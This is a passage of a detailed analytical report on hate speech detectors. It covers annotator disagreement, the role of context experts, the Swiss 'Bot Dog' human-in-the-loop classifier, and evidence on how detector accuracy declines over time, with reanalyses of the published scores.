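Fact-checkers from the same country labelled some of the same passages and often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24). A second fact-checker agreed with 78% of "derogatory" labels, 40% of "exclusionary" labels and only 19% of "dangerous" ones. They agreed much more on which group a passage targeted (kappa was 0.69). The task was harder than in most hate speech studies because the dataset contained no harmless passages, which are easier to recognise. Even so, the weak agreement matters in practice, because second fact-checkers confirmed only 46% of the labels that called for removal. *Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation* nevertheless describes the choice between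 removing a passage and leaving it up as fairly easy to agree on.

### A detector trained on the fact-checkers' labels

Maronikolakis and colleagues fine-tuned several language models to sort the passages into the three types. The figures below are for multilingual BERT, which handles all the languages in the dataset. The researchers call the measure F1, but the figures behave like recall for each type, because a program that labels everything derogatory scores 100 on derogatory passages and 0 on the others.

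| Share of "dangerous" passages recognised | Second fact-checker | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0% | 49% |
| Germany | 0% | 0% |
| India | 5% | 81% |
| Kenya | 57% | 49% |

Germany had too few dangerous passages for its figures to be reliable. The strangest result came from India, where the detector matched the original labels far more often than a second Indian fact-checker did. The detector had probably learned the habits of the people who collected the passages, including their usual topics and how readily they called something dangerous. A 2022 classifier is unlikely to have understood Indian politics better than a professional who follows it every day. A high score here shows that the detector can imitate particular experts, which is useful only if developers want those experts' judgment.

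The detectors transferred badly between countries. A model trained on Indian passages recognised only 6% of the dangerous Kenyan ones, and a model trained on Kenyan passages recognised 29% of the dangerous Indian ones. Language alone does not explain this. When the researchers used only English passages and the English version of BERT, a model trained in Kenya recognised 75% of dangerous speech there but 19% in India. (The English model trained in India recognised none in either country, so the comparison works in only one direction.)

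These results support collecting examples in the country where the detector will be used. They do not show that the labellers had to be fact-checkers, or even live there, because no outsiders labelled the same passages. The closest available comparison is with Perspective, Google's general-purpose toxicity detector. On English passages that the fact-checkers labelled exclusionary, its average "identity attack" score was 0.51 for India and 0.21 for Kenya. Perspective may have missed insults that Kenyans would recognise, but the Kenyan team may also have applied the label to milder passages, and the project's categories do not correspond exactly to Google's.

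### Experts who flag less, and experts who disagree

In Chicago, the people with inside knowledge flagged more than the others. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) summarises a 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem that found the reverse for hate speech, with less experienced annotators more likely than experienced ones to apply the label. The two findings are compatible, because someone who knows a community may recognise a threat in a gesture and also recognise that a rude word is a joke. The Chicago study has a small example of insiders labelling less. When the groups disagreed about substance use in a tweet that showed a joint, it was almost always the students who applied the label.

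Instructions and discussion can change labels as much as background does. The Myanmar annotators became much stricter after their first discussion, and in a study of misogyny on Twitter the labels shifted when the answer options changed. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues asked 109 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label tweets from a set of 140. Each worker first labeled 15 tweets as "hate speech" or "not hate speech", then labeled another 15 as one of five types of hate speech or "not hate speech".

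The researchers compared the workers' labels with their own. Two of them had labelled 14,000 tweets, and a third, an expert in anti-discrimination and media law, had resolved their disagreements. By these labels, 50 of the 140 tweets were hateful. In the first round, the workers flagged about half of the hateful tweets and 28% of the harmless ones. In the second, they flagged 75% of the hateful tweets but also 50% of the harmless ones. Offering five ways to say yes seems to have made the workers say yes more often, although the instructions also changed, as did the tweets each worker saw.

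Agreement with the experts also varied with the workers' politics. In the first round, left-leaning workers matched the experts on 70% of tweets, centrists on 58% and right-leaning workers on 63%. Labeling every tweet harmless would have matched the experts on 64%. Right-leaning workers flagged more tweets as misogynistic than left-leaning workers did, 42% against 29%.

Left-leaning workers may have been more accurate because they understood the definition better or took more care. They may also have shared the experts' outlook, in which case "accuracy" partly measures political similarity. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that their expert labels are not the same as ground truth. The concern also applies to AI4Dignity, which deliberately chose fact-checkers with a commitment to social justice. These experts may agree with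 one another because they know the same facts or because they hold the same values, and measures of agreement cannot separate the two.

Formal expertise does not guarantee agreement either. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, gave three people with training in law or criminology 100 English tweets that crowd workers had already labelled as hateful. The three read the hate speech laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom and decided which tweets could be prosecuted under each, which took them about ten hours. Pairwise agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.12 to 0.61 and was lowest for Greek law. All three agreed on only four prosecutable tweets under Greek law, nine under Italian law and eight under UK law.

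Prosecution is a much higher bar than a platform's rules, and these were experts in law, not in the communities concerned. But any moderator would recognize one of their disagreements, over the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two of the three did not think the wording necessarily showed a racial motive. The third considered the tweet's timing and its reference to the US-Mexico border wall, and judged it prosecutable. Korre and colleagues do not regard either side as wrong, and conclude that the guidelines should have specified whether political background counts.

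### Knowledge and authority

People who argue for using context experts often conflate the claim that these experts know what a phrase means with the claim that they should decide whether it is acceptable. The two claims need different support because the first is about knowledge and the second is about authority.

Knowledge of what a phrase means can be checked, at least roughly, by asking other members of the community or looking at how people use it. AI4Dignity reports that Luo speakers in Kenya used "Jorabuon", from a word for potatoes, to talk about Kikuyu people without being understood by them. In the project's Indian example, one fact-checker saw nothing hostile in the Hindi phrase "ke naam par" ("in the name of"), but another explained that people use it to mock members of disadvantaged castes for taking reserved university places and jobs. The first fact-checker was also an Indian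 insider, so knowing a country from the inside does not mean knowing every insult used there. A project that relies on one or two context experts will miss some of what other insiders know.

Other questions in AI4Dignity were about who had the authority to decide what a category covered. An Indian fact-checker asked whether to count communists' attacks on right-wingers in Kerala as exclusionary, since right-wingers are a minority in that state. The researchers said no, reasoning that a local minority that spreads dehumanising language does not need this protection. The answer depended on whom the category was meant to protect, which the researchers decided, and not on any missing information about Kerala.

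The fact-checkers got some of the rules changed, but the researchers made the final decisions. One Kenyan fact-checker classed the Kikuyu and Kalenjin as ethnic minorities because most other groups opposed them, while another pointed out that they were large and politically powerful. The project added a category for "large ethnic groups" and had the team relabel over half of the Kenyan passages. The German team wanted to separate refugees from immigrants in the labels, but the project did not manage to do this.

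Fleisig and colleagues argue for giving targeted groups more say because a group's members are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms it. Members are the people most affected, and they are likely to have the most relevant experience. If outsiders, or an LLM, could learn what members know from experience, the second reason would lose force, but the first would still hold because it concerns authority rather than knowledge.

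*Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation*, however, warns that annotators may miss hate that does not target them and read too much hate into speech that does. Members of a group also disagree, so a project still has to decide whose opinion counts. On most platforms, someone other than the annotators already sets the rules. One crowd worker interviewed by Hettiachchi and colleagues said she followed the requester's rules even though she did not think the result was always hate speech. Laws also restrict what counts. Korre and colleagues note that the Italian law they used does not cover gender, so many tweets attacking women fell outside it, however well the annotators understood them.

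The distinction affects how a detector's owners should use context experts after launch. If the problem is new slang, a small group of well-informed people can explain it, and other annotators or a model can try to apply the explanation. If people disagree about what should count as hate speech, more explanations of slang will not resolve the disagreement, and someone with the authority to change the rules has to do so.

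### Do expert labels produce better detectors?

It is easier to show that experts label differently than to show that their labels improve a detector. The Chicago project offers one indirect result, a part-of-speech tagger (a program that identifies nouns, verbs and so on) that Frey and colleagues describe as drawing on the context experts' interpretations. It was 89.8% accurate on tweets from the project, compared with 81.5% for an existing Twitter tagger. But the new tagger was designed for these tweets, so the local material, rather than the experts, may account for much of the gain. More accurate part-of-speech tagging also does not necessarily improve the detection of threats.

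Korre and colleagues had Qwen2-7B, a small LLM from 2024, label 1,000 more tweets, and found that adding these labels did not improve classifiers trained on the legal experts' judgments. This counts against replacing experts with that particular model, but current LLMs are far stronger, and 100 expert-labelled tweets were too few to detect a modest improvement.

A direct test would have experts and non-experts label the same posts, train an identical detector on each set of labels, and compare the two detectors. Patton and colleagues had both sets of labels for their tweets but compared only the labels. Such a test also needs a gold set that doesn't favour either detector. Whichever group supplies the gold labels, the detector trained on that group's labels has an advantage. For threats, researchers could check which tweets preceded actual violence. Hate speech rarely has such a clear outcome,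 but they could ask a separate panel of people from the targeted group to label the gold set.

Fleisig and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a post's offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 4. Given only the text, the model was off by an average of 0.88 points. Adding the annotator's demographic details reduced the error to 0.79, as did adding their answers to a short survey about their experience of online content, including whether they had been targets of abuse. Adding both reduced it to 0.69. A second model predicted which group a post was about, so that the system could estimate how members of that group would rate it. Developers can then consider a small group's likely opinion even when the majority would outvote it. The estimates still depend on members of that group having rated enough posts, and the ratings in the training data cannot reflect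 slurs that appeared later.

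## Switzerland, 2019 to 2022: a detector retrained by its users

The Myanmar team published no results for a retrained detector, but a Swiss project built its whole system around retraining. In *Human-in-the-Loop Hate Speech Classification in a Multilingual Context*, Kotarcic, Hangartner and colleagues (2022) describe a detector for German and French that they developed with three national online newspapers and Stop Hate Speech, a campaign run by alliance F, the umbrella organisation of Swiss women's associations. They conclude that continuous human maintenance is of "vital importance" after launch. Their results show that the detector's scores fell on some new material, but provide much weaker evidence that people's corrections brought the scores back up.

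The team wanted a Swiss detector because existing ones missed Swiss insults. Readers outside the country may see nothing wrong with a comment about "gym shorts" and a "leased BMW", but it is a jibe at men from the Balkans. Calling Green politicians "watermelons" accuses them of being green on the outside and red on the inside. The watermelon insult counts as hate speech only because the team added political orientation, social status and appearance to the characteristics in the UN's definition. Including political orientation greatly widened what counted, since 62% of the German tweets that the Swiss annotators labelled as hate speech targeted people for their politics. The guidelines in Myanmar, by contrast, excluded attacks on a politician's ideology.

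### One comment's way through the loop

Suppose a reader posts the comment about the leased BMW under a newspaper article.

1. The system collects the comment, and the classifier gives it a score, say 0.87.
2. Because the score is above 0.5, the comment gets the provisional label "hateful". Kotarcic and colleagues call such labels "weak".
3. An app lists comments from the highest score to the lowest. A person reads this one, agrees that it is hateful and marks nationality as the target. It now has a confirmed, or "strong", label. If the person had disagreed, the confirmed label would have been "not hateful".
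4. The system balances the newly checked comments. If people have confirmed 300 as hateful and 700 as harmless, it keeps all 300 hateful ones and a random 300 of the harmless ones.
5. The balanced batch joins the existing training set.
6. After a set period, or once enough new comments have come in, the system retrains the classifier on the enlarged set. The next comment about gym shorts may then get a higher score.

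The team tried several ways of balancing the data, and discarding harmless comments worked best. Discarding also avoids the duplicates that may have inflated the Myanmar scores, but it wastes many labels. People labelled 422,046 different comments and tweets, of which about 99,000 were hateful or toxic (insulting, but with no recognisable target group). The largest training set contained 197,400 examples, so more than half of the labelled material was not used to train the final classifier.

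The loop did make hate easier to find. Each week the team sent annotators the comments with the highest scores. In the fifth week, only 5% of these were hateful or toxic. The team then replaced a simple word-counting classifier with multilingual BERT, the language model that AI4Dignity also used, and by the seventh week the share was 15%. Annotators could collect three times as many hateful examples from the same amount of reading. (A later German study compared letting a model choose the posts with picking them at random.)

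The classifier's F1 score rose from 75.8 to 80.5 out of 100 as the training set grew from 14,500 to 197,400 examples. Most of the gain came by 82,500 examples, when the score was 79.0. More than doubling the data after that added only 1.5 points. The evaluation posts changed from round to round, so these gains are approximate.

### Students, volunteers and the missing users

In the finished system, newspaper moderators and alliance F's volunteers are supposed to check the labels as they use it. In the published experiments, 19 trained students did most of this work. Sixteen political science students aged 20 to 27, including 15 native German speakers, labelled German text. Three French-speaking natural science students labelled French text. The students attended a workshop on the labelling scheme and discussed difficult cases every two weeks. The researchers also retrained the classifier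 by hand during the study instead of using the automatic process.

How much the volunteers contributed is less clear. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss App aims to counter hate speech online*, they signed up on a website and swiped left or right to train the detector, which the campaign called "Bot Dog". A project worker quoted by Deutsche Telekom said more than 1,200 people had rated about 300,000 comments in three years. But Kotarcic and colleagues attribute only the first batch of annotations specifically to the alliance F community. That batch covered 12,860 German comments and made up 3% of all annotations. The researchers may not have used the other ratings, or may have counted them elsewhere. A separate volunteer exercise, described in the University of Zurich's *Stop Hate Speech*, produced 1,500 ratings of 500 comments.

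The students were context experts in the loose sense used in Myanmar, since most had grown up with the languages and politics concerned. This helped them with Swiss newspaper comments, where they could also read the article, but not with tweets about events in Germany and Austria, which contained insults they did not know. Kotarcic and colleagues do not say whether any of the students belonged to the groups most often attacked, but they acknowledge that the labels may reflect the views of people of similar age and education.

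Agreement among the students who labelled posts was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.3 and 0.4. In most rounds only one student labelled each post, apart from 60 shared posts in each weekly set. The students also reported becoming desensitised to hateful language, and when they reread some posts, they found they would now label them differently. *Less Hate Online*, a University of Zurich article by Eberhard, reports that the algorithm recognises hate "almost as well as humans", but this is a weak standard if those humans agreed with one another as little as the students did.

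### What a score of 0.90 means

For 15 weeks after launch, annotators checked German tweets from the whole range of scores that led to a provisional label of "hateful".

| Classifier's score | Tweets checked | Confirmed as hateful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 3,995 | 3,601 | 90% |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 7,717 | 5,458 | 71% |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 7,952 | 4,197 | 53% |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 7,951 | 3,274 | 41% |
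| 0.50 to 0.59 | 6,207 | 1,897 | 31% |

About a fifth of the tweets counted here as hateful were merely toxic.

Tweets with higher scores were more often hateful, but the scores were not reliable probabilities. If they had been, around 55% of the tweets in the lowest band would have been hateful, rather than 31%. This is likely in part because the training data had been balanced so that half the examples were hateful, while hate was much rarer among the tweets the classifier later scored.

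Kotarcic and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.90, or 0.85 for users who can tolerate more errors. At 0.85, about 82% of flagged tweets were hateful, but only 36% of the hateful tweets in the sample scored that high, and 20% reached 0.90. The middle score bands are so similar in size that the team may have sampled a set number of tweets from each, in which case the shares on Twitter as a whole would differ. A high threshold suits volunteers who want to reply to hateful tweets and need to find only some of them, but a newspaper using one to keep hate off its website would miss most of it.

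The table also shows why there is good reason to check provisional labels before using them for training. People rejected 15,395 of the 33,822 labels in this round, or 46%. A system that retrained itself on its own labels would have learned from those mistakes. It could have used only labels with scores above 0.90, of which about 10% were wrong, but then it would have learned mainly from cases it already recognised. Kotarcic and colleagues did not test either option. An LLM could do the checking instead of people if it did it equally well.

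They tried to save labour by generating new examples automatically, for instance by replacing words with synonyms. The altered posts were often no longer hateful but kept the "hateful" label, and in Swiss German dialects even the wording was wrong. They were using the tools of 2022, and current LLMs are much better at rewriting text.

### Another platform, another newspaper

The team trained the classifier on newspaper comments, tweets or both, and tested each version on newly labelled material to measure the effect of moving the classifier between platforms. The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless posts in proportion to the number of each.

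| Training material | Initial evaluation | New comments | New tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 79.6 | 78.8 | 65.4 |
| Tweets | 76.4 | 68.3 | 70.7 |
| Both | 79.2 | 74.9 | 69.4 |

The classifier trained on comments scored 14.2 points lower on Twitter. Only part of that drop came from the change of platform, because even the classifier trained on tweets scored just 70.7 on the new tweets. If the team tested both on the same set, training on comments instead of tweets accounted for about five points of the drop, and the rest came from tweets being harder to classify or from the way the team selected them. On comments, training on tweets instead lowered the score by about ten points.

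Adding tweets to the training comments raised the detector's score on new tweets by four points but lowered its score on new comments by the same amount. This suggests that labels from a new source can help a detector work on that source. However, an organisation that trains one classifier on every new source could make it worse at its original job, and might do better to keep a separate classifier for each source.

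A classifier trained on the first newspaper had an F1 of 75.5 on the second and 94.1 on the third, far better than on the first. Kotarcic and colleagues attribute the 94.1 to clearer cases of hate in the third newspaper's comments. A simpler explanation is that the test probably measured how much of the sample was hateful and very little about the classifier. People judged 5,770 of the 6,042 comments they checked from that newspaper to be hateful or toxic. If just over 96% of the test sample was hateful, a program that called every comment hateful would have a weighted precision of 92.2, a recall of 96.0 and an F1 of 94.1. Those are exactly the published figures, and they did not change when the team added the second newspaper to the training data.

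### Large losses, small losses and different tests

The team also trained classifiers on comments from January 2019 up to various dates and tested them on later comments.

| Training data up to | Tested on | Evaluation F1 | Test F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | July 2019 to July 2021 | 74.5 | 51.5 | −23.0 |
| December 2019 | January 2020 to July 2021 | 79.5 | 60.0 | −19.5 |
| June 2020 | July 2020 to July 2021 | 79.5 | 79.0 | −0.5 |
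| December 2020 | January to July 2021 | 79.6 | 77.2 | −2.4 |
| June 2021 | July 2021 | 79.1 | 78.9 | −0.2 |
| July 2021 | January to March 2022 | 79.8 | 65.5 | −14.3 |

Kotarcic and colleagues conclude that the classifier becomes less accurate the further the test comments are from the training period. The first and last rows fit this, but the middle ones do not. A classifier trained on data up to June 2020 lost half a point over the following 13 months, while one trained up to July 2021 lost 14.3 points on a test period that began five months later. If these figures measure drift, it came in bursts. The start of the pandemic could explain the first two losses, since those classifiers were trained only on comments from 2019, which contained no arguments about COVID-19. Russia's invasion of Ukraine during the last test period also gave commenters new subjects for hate speech.

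However, the tests also differed in how many of the comments were hateful. The initial evaluations used data that was half hateful and half harmless. The later tests did not, but their mix can be roughly estimated from the published precision, recall and F1, which are rounded. These scores alone do not show which class was rarer, so the estimates below assume that it was hate in the third row and harmless comments in the last. About a tenth of all the labelled German comments were hateful or toxic, but people confirmed 70% of the comments they checked from the first newspaper after launch.

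| | Trained to June 2020 | Trained to July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Published weighted F1 | 79.0 | 65.5 |
| Test comments that were hateful | about 12% | about 73% |
| Hateful comments caught | about 50% | about 93% |
| Flags that were correct | about 25% | about 74% |
| F1 for hateful comments only | about 33 | about 83 |

By these estimates, the classifier that seemed stable was poor at finding hate. Its weighted score was high because most of the comments were harmless. The classifier that seemed to have collapsed caught nearly all the hate in its test, but its score was low because it also flagged almost nine in ten harmless comments.

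This would make sense if the harmless comments in the last test were ones that a similar classifier had already flagged. Kotarcic and colleagues state that they carried out the evaluation after launch on posts the system had classified as hate speech. The harmless posts in such a sample are all false alarms, so a classifier with similar habits will get most of them wrong even if language has not changed at all. The drop of 14.3 points may therefore have more to do with the choice of comments than with the passage of time. Language may have changed as well, but this comparison cannot show by how much. (Later studies of news comments measured decay with better-matched tests.)

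The initial evaluations may also have overstated how well the classifier worked, because the team divided its data at random and a small number of people write most of the hate. Achermann (2023), who founded the Stop Hate Speech project, reported that at three Swiss newspapers the most hateful 0.5% of users accounted for an average of 55% of the hate. A random split would put comments by the same people in both the training and evaluation data. A classifier that had learned their favourite phrases would score well in the evaluation but do worse once those people left or changed subject.

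### The hate nobody checked

A person who checks only flagged comments can correct false alarms but can't find the hate that the classifier missed or tell how much there is. Suppose the classifier flags 500 out of 10,000 comments and people confirm 400 of them, for a precision of 80%. If 1% of the other 9,500 comments are hateful, it has missed 95 and its recall is 81%. If 4% are hateful, it has missed 380 and its recall is 51%.

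The gap affects training too. A new slur that resembles nothing in the training data will get a low score and stay near the bottom of the app's list. Nobody will confirm it as hateful, so the next version of the classifier will not learn it. The Myanmar detector had a similar weakness, which the context experts exposed by reading new posts.

During the first round of labelling, the Swiss team's annotators read 15,000 comments that had scored below the threshold and been marked as harmless. They found 128 hateful or toxic ones, just under 1%. This is reassuring, but it does not give the detector's recall, because the team had chosen the comments by their scores and the check took place long before launch. At that rate, an annotator has to read about 117 comments to find one that the classifier missed, which shows why people seldom make such checks.

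### Did people repair the detector?

Kotarcic and colleagues did not run either of two comparisons that could have measured the benefit of human upkeep. They could have retrained a copy of the July 2021 classifier on comments that people labelled during the autumn, then tested it and the unchanged original on the same random sample from early 2022. The difference in performance would have been the benefit of retraining. They could also have trained a third version on the classifier's own provisional labels to see how much of that benefit needed people.

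The results by date are mixed. The classifier trained on 2019 comments scored 60.0 on later ones, and the one also trained on comments from the first half of 2020 scored 79.0. It may have learned the vocabulary of the pandemic from the extra six months, but it also had more training data and was tested on a different period. After that, newer labels made no visible difference. The classifier trained up to June 2020 scored 79.0 on the following 13 months, while those with another six and twelve months of labels scored 77.2 and 78.9 on the later parts of the same period. Because of the problems with the tests, all of these comparisons are weak evidence.

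Kotarcic and colleagues think that a finished classifier would need fewer new labels and less frequent retraining, except when language shifts dramatically. Their table seems consistent with this, if the pandemic was one such shift. But somebody has to notice the shift, and a team that checks only flagged posts could easily miss it.

The team compared classifiers that treated toxic comments as hateful, left them out of the training data, or treated them as harmless. The first two scored almost the same, 79.2 and 79.8, though the first was also trained on tweets. When the researchers read the predictions, they found that leaving out toxic comments made the classifier better at picking out attacks on specific groups, which was not clear from the scores. They launched that version.

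### After the project

The system was hard for its users to take over. Confidentiality agreements with the newspapers kept the comments off commercial cloud services, so the team had to use the university's computers. At the time, the classifier needed retraining every week, but each run took about eight hours on 16 graphics processors, after a wait of up to a week. An attempt to use the processors more efficiently disrupted other researchers' work. The same agreements prevented the team from publishing its data or code, so no outside group could check the results or take over the maintenance.

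At the time of publication, the detector still ran on university servers, and the researchers checked its performance after retraining. They warned that alliance F and the newspapers might lack the equipment to run and maintain it on their own. Moderators could keep confirming labels, but that would achieve little if nobody could retrain the detector.

The project avoided this by becoming an organisation. In *Stop Hate Speech* (2023), alliance F announced that it and the university ETH Zurich were creating the Public Discourse Foundation, which would take over the work in April 2023. Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, a charitable foundation, gave 300,000 Swiss francs over two years, and ETH Zurich gave 100,000. Dominik Hangartner, one of the researchers who built the detector, became president of the new foundation's board, so some of the expertise moved with the project.

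Morgane Bonvallat, the project's head, said in an interview for Leitenberg's *Bot Dog* (2024) that the algorithm needed constant training because hateful language changes with world events. Without it, she said, the algorithm's precision could fall sharply, but she gave no measurement. According to Swissinfo's *How counterspeech is tackling hate speech in 2025* (2025), the foundation originally planned to scan social networks, but the big platforms can no longer be searched freely, so it now works with major Swiss media companies to monitor their comments.

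One result is the Public Discourse Indicator, which tracks toxic and hateful comments on Swiss news websites over time. INACH, an international network against online hate that the foundation has joined, reports that 5.4% of comments in 2025 were hate speech, and that 5% of commenters wrote 78% of them. Neither INACH nor Leitenberg gives a current accuracy figure or a retraining schedule. Both matter because an outdated classifier will miss hate expressed in new language, which will look like a decline in hate, while retraining may change the measured rate even if commenters have not changed. Running the old and new versions on the same comments for a few weeks would distinguish the effect of retraining from a real change in the comments.

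Swiss newspapers have automated more of their moderation. In *Leserkommentare*, Porchet (2026) surveyed the main publishers in November 2026 and found that all of them used AI, though she does not say whether any of their tools came from Bot Dog. The tool at *20 Minuten*, which receives about 10,000 comments a day, can publish or block comments by itself, and staff check unclear cases. At Ringier, the algorithm can block comments, but a person must check each comment before it is published. Commenters there can revise a blocked comment or object to the decision.

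Tamedia trained its tool on its guidelines and its moderators' past decisions. The tool handles only some of the comments, and the company would not tell Porchet how many people moderate the rest. With automatic blocking, a wrongly blocked comment may go unnoticed unless its writer complains, which is the opposite of the blind spot in the Swiss study. A subscriber to Tamedia's *Basler Zeitung* complained after the site rejected several of his comments, including one that read "Danke, Rudi!" ("Thanks, Rudi!"), but he never received an answer.

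## How much accuracy is lost over time? News comments in the pandemic and newer language models

The Swiss detector's 14.3-point drop was hard to interpret because the tests before and after it used different kinds of comments. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) made a cleaner comparison in *No Time Like the Present*, training classifiers on German news comments from before the COVID-19 pandemic and testing them on comments written during it. The published score fell steeply, but much of the fall probably came from a change in the mix of comments. Studies of newer language models have the same problem, and some found almost no decline.

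### A German newspaper before and during COVID-19

One of Germany's largest newspapers supplied 256,173 comments that readers had submitted between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had checked each comment before publication and rejected 16,850 (6.6%). Justen and colleagues used these decisions as labels, so their classifiers learned to detect comments the newspaper would not publish, a broader category than hate speech.

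Most researchers test a detector with a random split, in which they shuffle all their posts and hold some back for the test, so the training and test posts come from the same months. In a chronological split, they train on earlier posts and test on later ones, which is closer to real use.

To compare the two methods, Justen and colleagues trained two classifiers on equal numbers of comments and tested both on the same set of comments from November 2019 to June 2020. They trained one classifier only on comments written before the test period, and the other on comments spread over all 20 months, about a third of them from the test period. Neither training set included any of the test comments.

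The classifier trained partly on recent data had an F1 of 0.632 over the whole test, and the one trained only on older data had an F1 of 0.590. A random split would therefore have overstated performance on future comments by about four points. The gap was much wider in some months.

| | F1, older data only | F1, some recent data | Average recall, older data only | Average recall, some recent data |
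|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.661 | 0.693 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.659 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.603 | 0.677 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.605 | 0.666 |

The classifier trained only on older comments lost 18 points of F1 between November and June. The classifier also trained on pandemic comments still lost 12. Justen and colleagues suggest that the older comments in its training data limited its performance.

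The recall figures point to another explanation. The published scores are consistent with macro-averages, so "recall" here is the mean of the share of rejected comments that the classifier caught and the share of accepted comments that it let through. Unlike F1, this mean does not depend on how many comments of each kind are in the test. It fell by only about six points for the first classifier and three for the second.

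Justen and colleagues balanced rejected and accepted comments across the whole dataset, but not within each month. Both classifiers' scores fit a test set split about 54 to 46 between the two kinds in November and about 26 to 74 by June. The averages are not enough to tell which kind had become rarer. If the November mix had continued, the first classifier's F1 in June would have been about 0.58 instead of 0.47. By this estimate, more than half of its apparent decline came from the change in the mix.

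The rest of the loss appears to be real, and it came suddenly. The average recall of the classifier trained only on older data dropped in February and March, then stayed roughly level until June. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in the comments of January and February and 3,019 times in those of March and April. The classifiers used counts of common words and word pairs, so one trained only on pre-pandemic comments could learn nothing about "corona" or "lockdown". Developers now use language models that can learn about such events from general text, so the size of this loss is mainly of historical interest.

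In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five four-month periods, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 when the test period came after the training period, but hardly at all when it came before. They suggest this is because later stories keep using the vocabulary of earlier ones. However, whenever the pandemic months were used for testing, they came after the training period. If those comments were harder to classify or had an unusual mix, that would also make the drop in F1 on later periods look larger.

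### Large losses and almost none

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compares random and chronological splits on five datasets. It keeps the share of abusive posts the same in training and test sets, so changes in that share don't affect the comparison. The scores below are macro-F1 for fine-tuned BERT-type language models.

| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Chronological split | Change |
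|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | −16.9 |
| Italian, hate against immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | −9.7 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | −0.8 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | −0.7 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | −0.5 |

The Chinese dataset is the best evidence that detectors need not lose accuracy over time. Its makers searched for general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", and Jin and colleagues found that later posts used much the same gender-related vocabulary as earlier ones. A detector may stay accurate for years if it targets one kind of abuse whose topics change little.

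The English dataset with the largest loss was collected partly by searching for the name of an Australian television cooking contest, *My Kitchen Rules*, and most of the abusive tweets in its chronological test set were about that programme. The annotators knew the contestants and counted some attacks on them as sexist. A model whose training data did not include their names often classified such tweets as harmless unless they also contained a word like "girls". Even a model that other researchers had already trained on 11 hate and toxicity datasets detected only 40% of the abusive tweets in the chronological test, compared with 84% in the random one.

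Jin and colleagues then removed words linked to particular topics, which reduced this second model's loss from 12.9 to 9.7 points. Topics therefore explain part of the loss, as does the choice of search terms used to build the dataset. If a detector processed all the posts on a platform, the share about a cooking contest would not usually rise from almost none to nearly all.

The two test sets also differed in difficulty. Jin and colleagues gave both to OpenAssistant, a general language model that had no training on either set, and its F1 was seven points higher on the later tweets. The age of its training data cannot explain the gap, because the model was the same in both tests. More of the later tweets contained swear words, which may have made the abuse easier to recognise. Justen and colleagues avoided this difference in difficulty by giving both their classifiers the same test.

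When accuracy falls quickly, recent labels may be more useful than a large number of old ones. In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) studied Italian tweets about immigrants, a subject heavily influenced by events. According to Justen and colleagues, the study's BERT-type model lost 0.227 of F1 within six months of test data, and an older type of classifier lost 0.284. Florio and colleagues found that, with training data from a suitable period, the BERT-type model improved and needed fewer labelled tweets than the older classifier.

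### Twenty language models and six years of posts

Newer models learn from far more text, and many can classify posts without any hate speech examples. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes them robust to changes in language. They ran two experiments on 20 models and asked those that accept prompts to label each text "respectful" or "toxic".

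The first experiment used English-language Reddit posts from a Singapore dataset covering 2017 to 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues calculated separate F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts in each year, then averaged them over the six years.

| Model | Hateful, 2017 | Hateful, 2022 | Harmless, 2017 | Harmless, 2022 | Six-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
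| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Perspective API | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| FLAN-T5-small | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Most models scored lower on hateful posts in 2022 than in 2017, but higher on harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that the models do not handle changing language well, perhaps because they rely on older meanings of words. "Gammon", for example, was a kind of ham before it became a British political insult.

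The scores of FLAN-T5-small suggest a simpler explanation, which is that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the test in 2017 to about 29% in 2022. The model apparently called every post harmless, yet its score on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. A model that always gives that answer can improve only if a larger share of the posts is harmless.

This change alone would lower the F1 for hateful posts, because a smaller share of flags would be correct. GPT-4o's published scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years and wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022. If it had kept its 2017 rates in 2022, its F1 would still have fallen from 0.76 to about 0.64. The change in the mix of hateful and harmless posts therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the drop.

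The experiment also says little about deployment. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so none of the posts came from its future.

### New words in the same sentence

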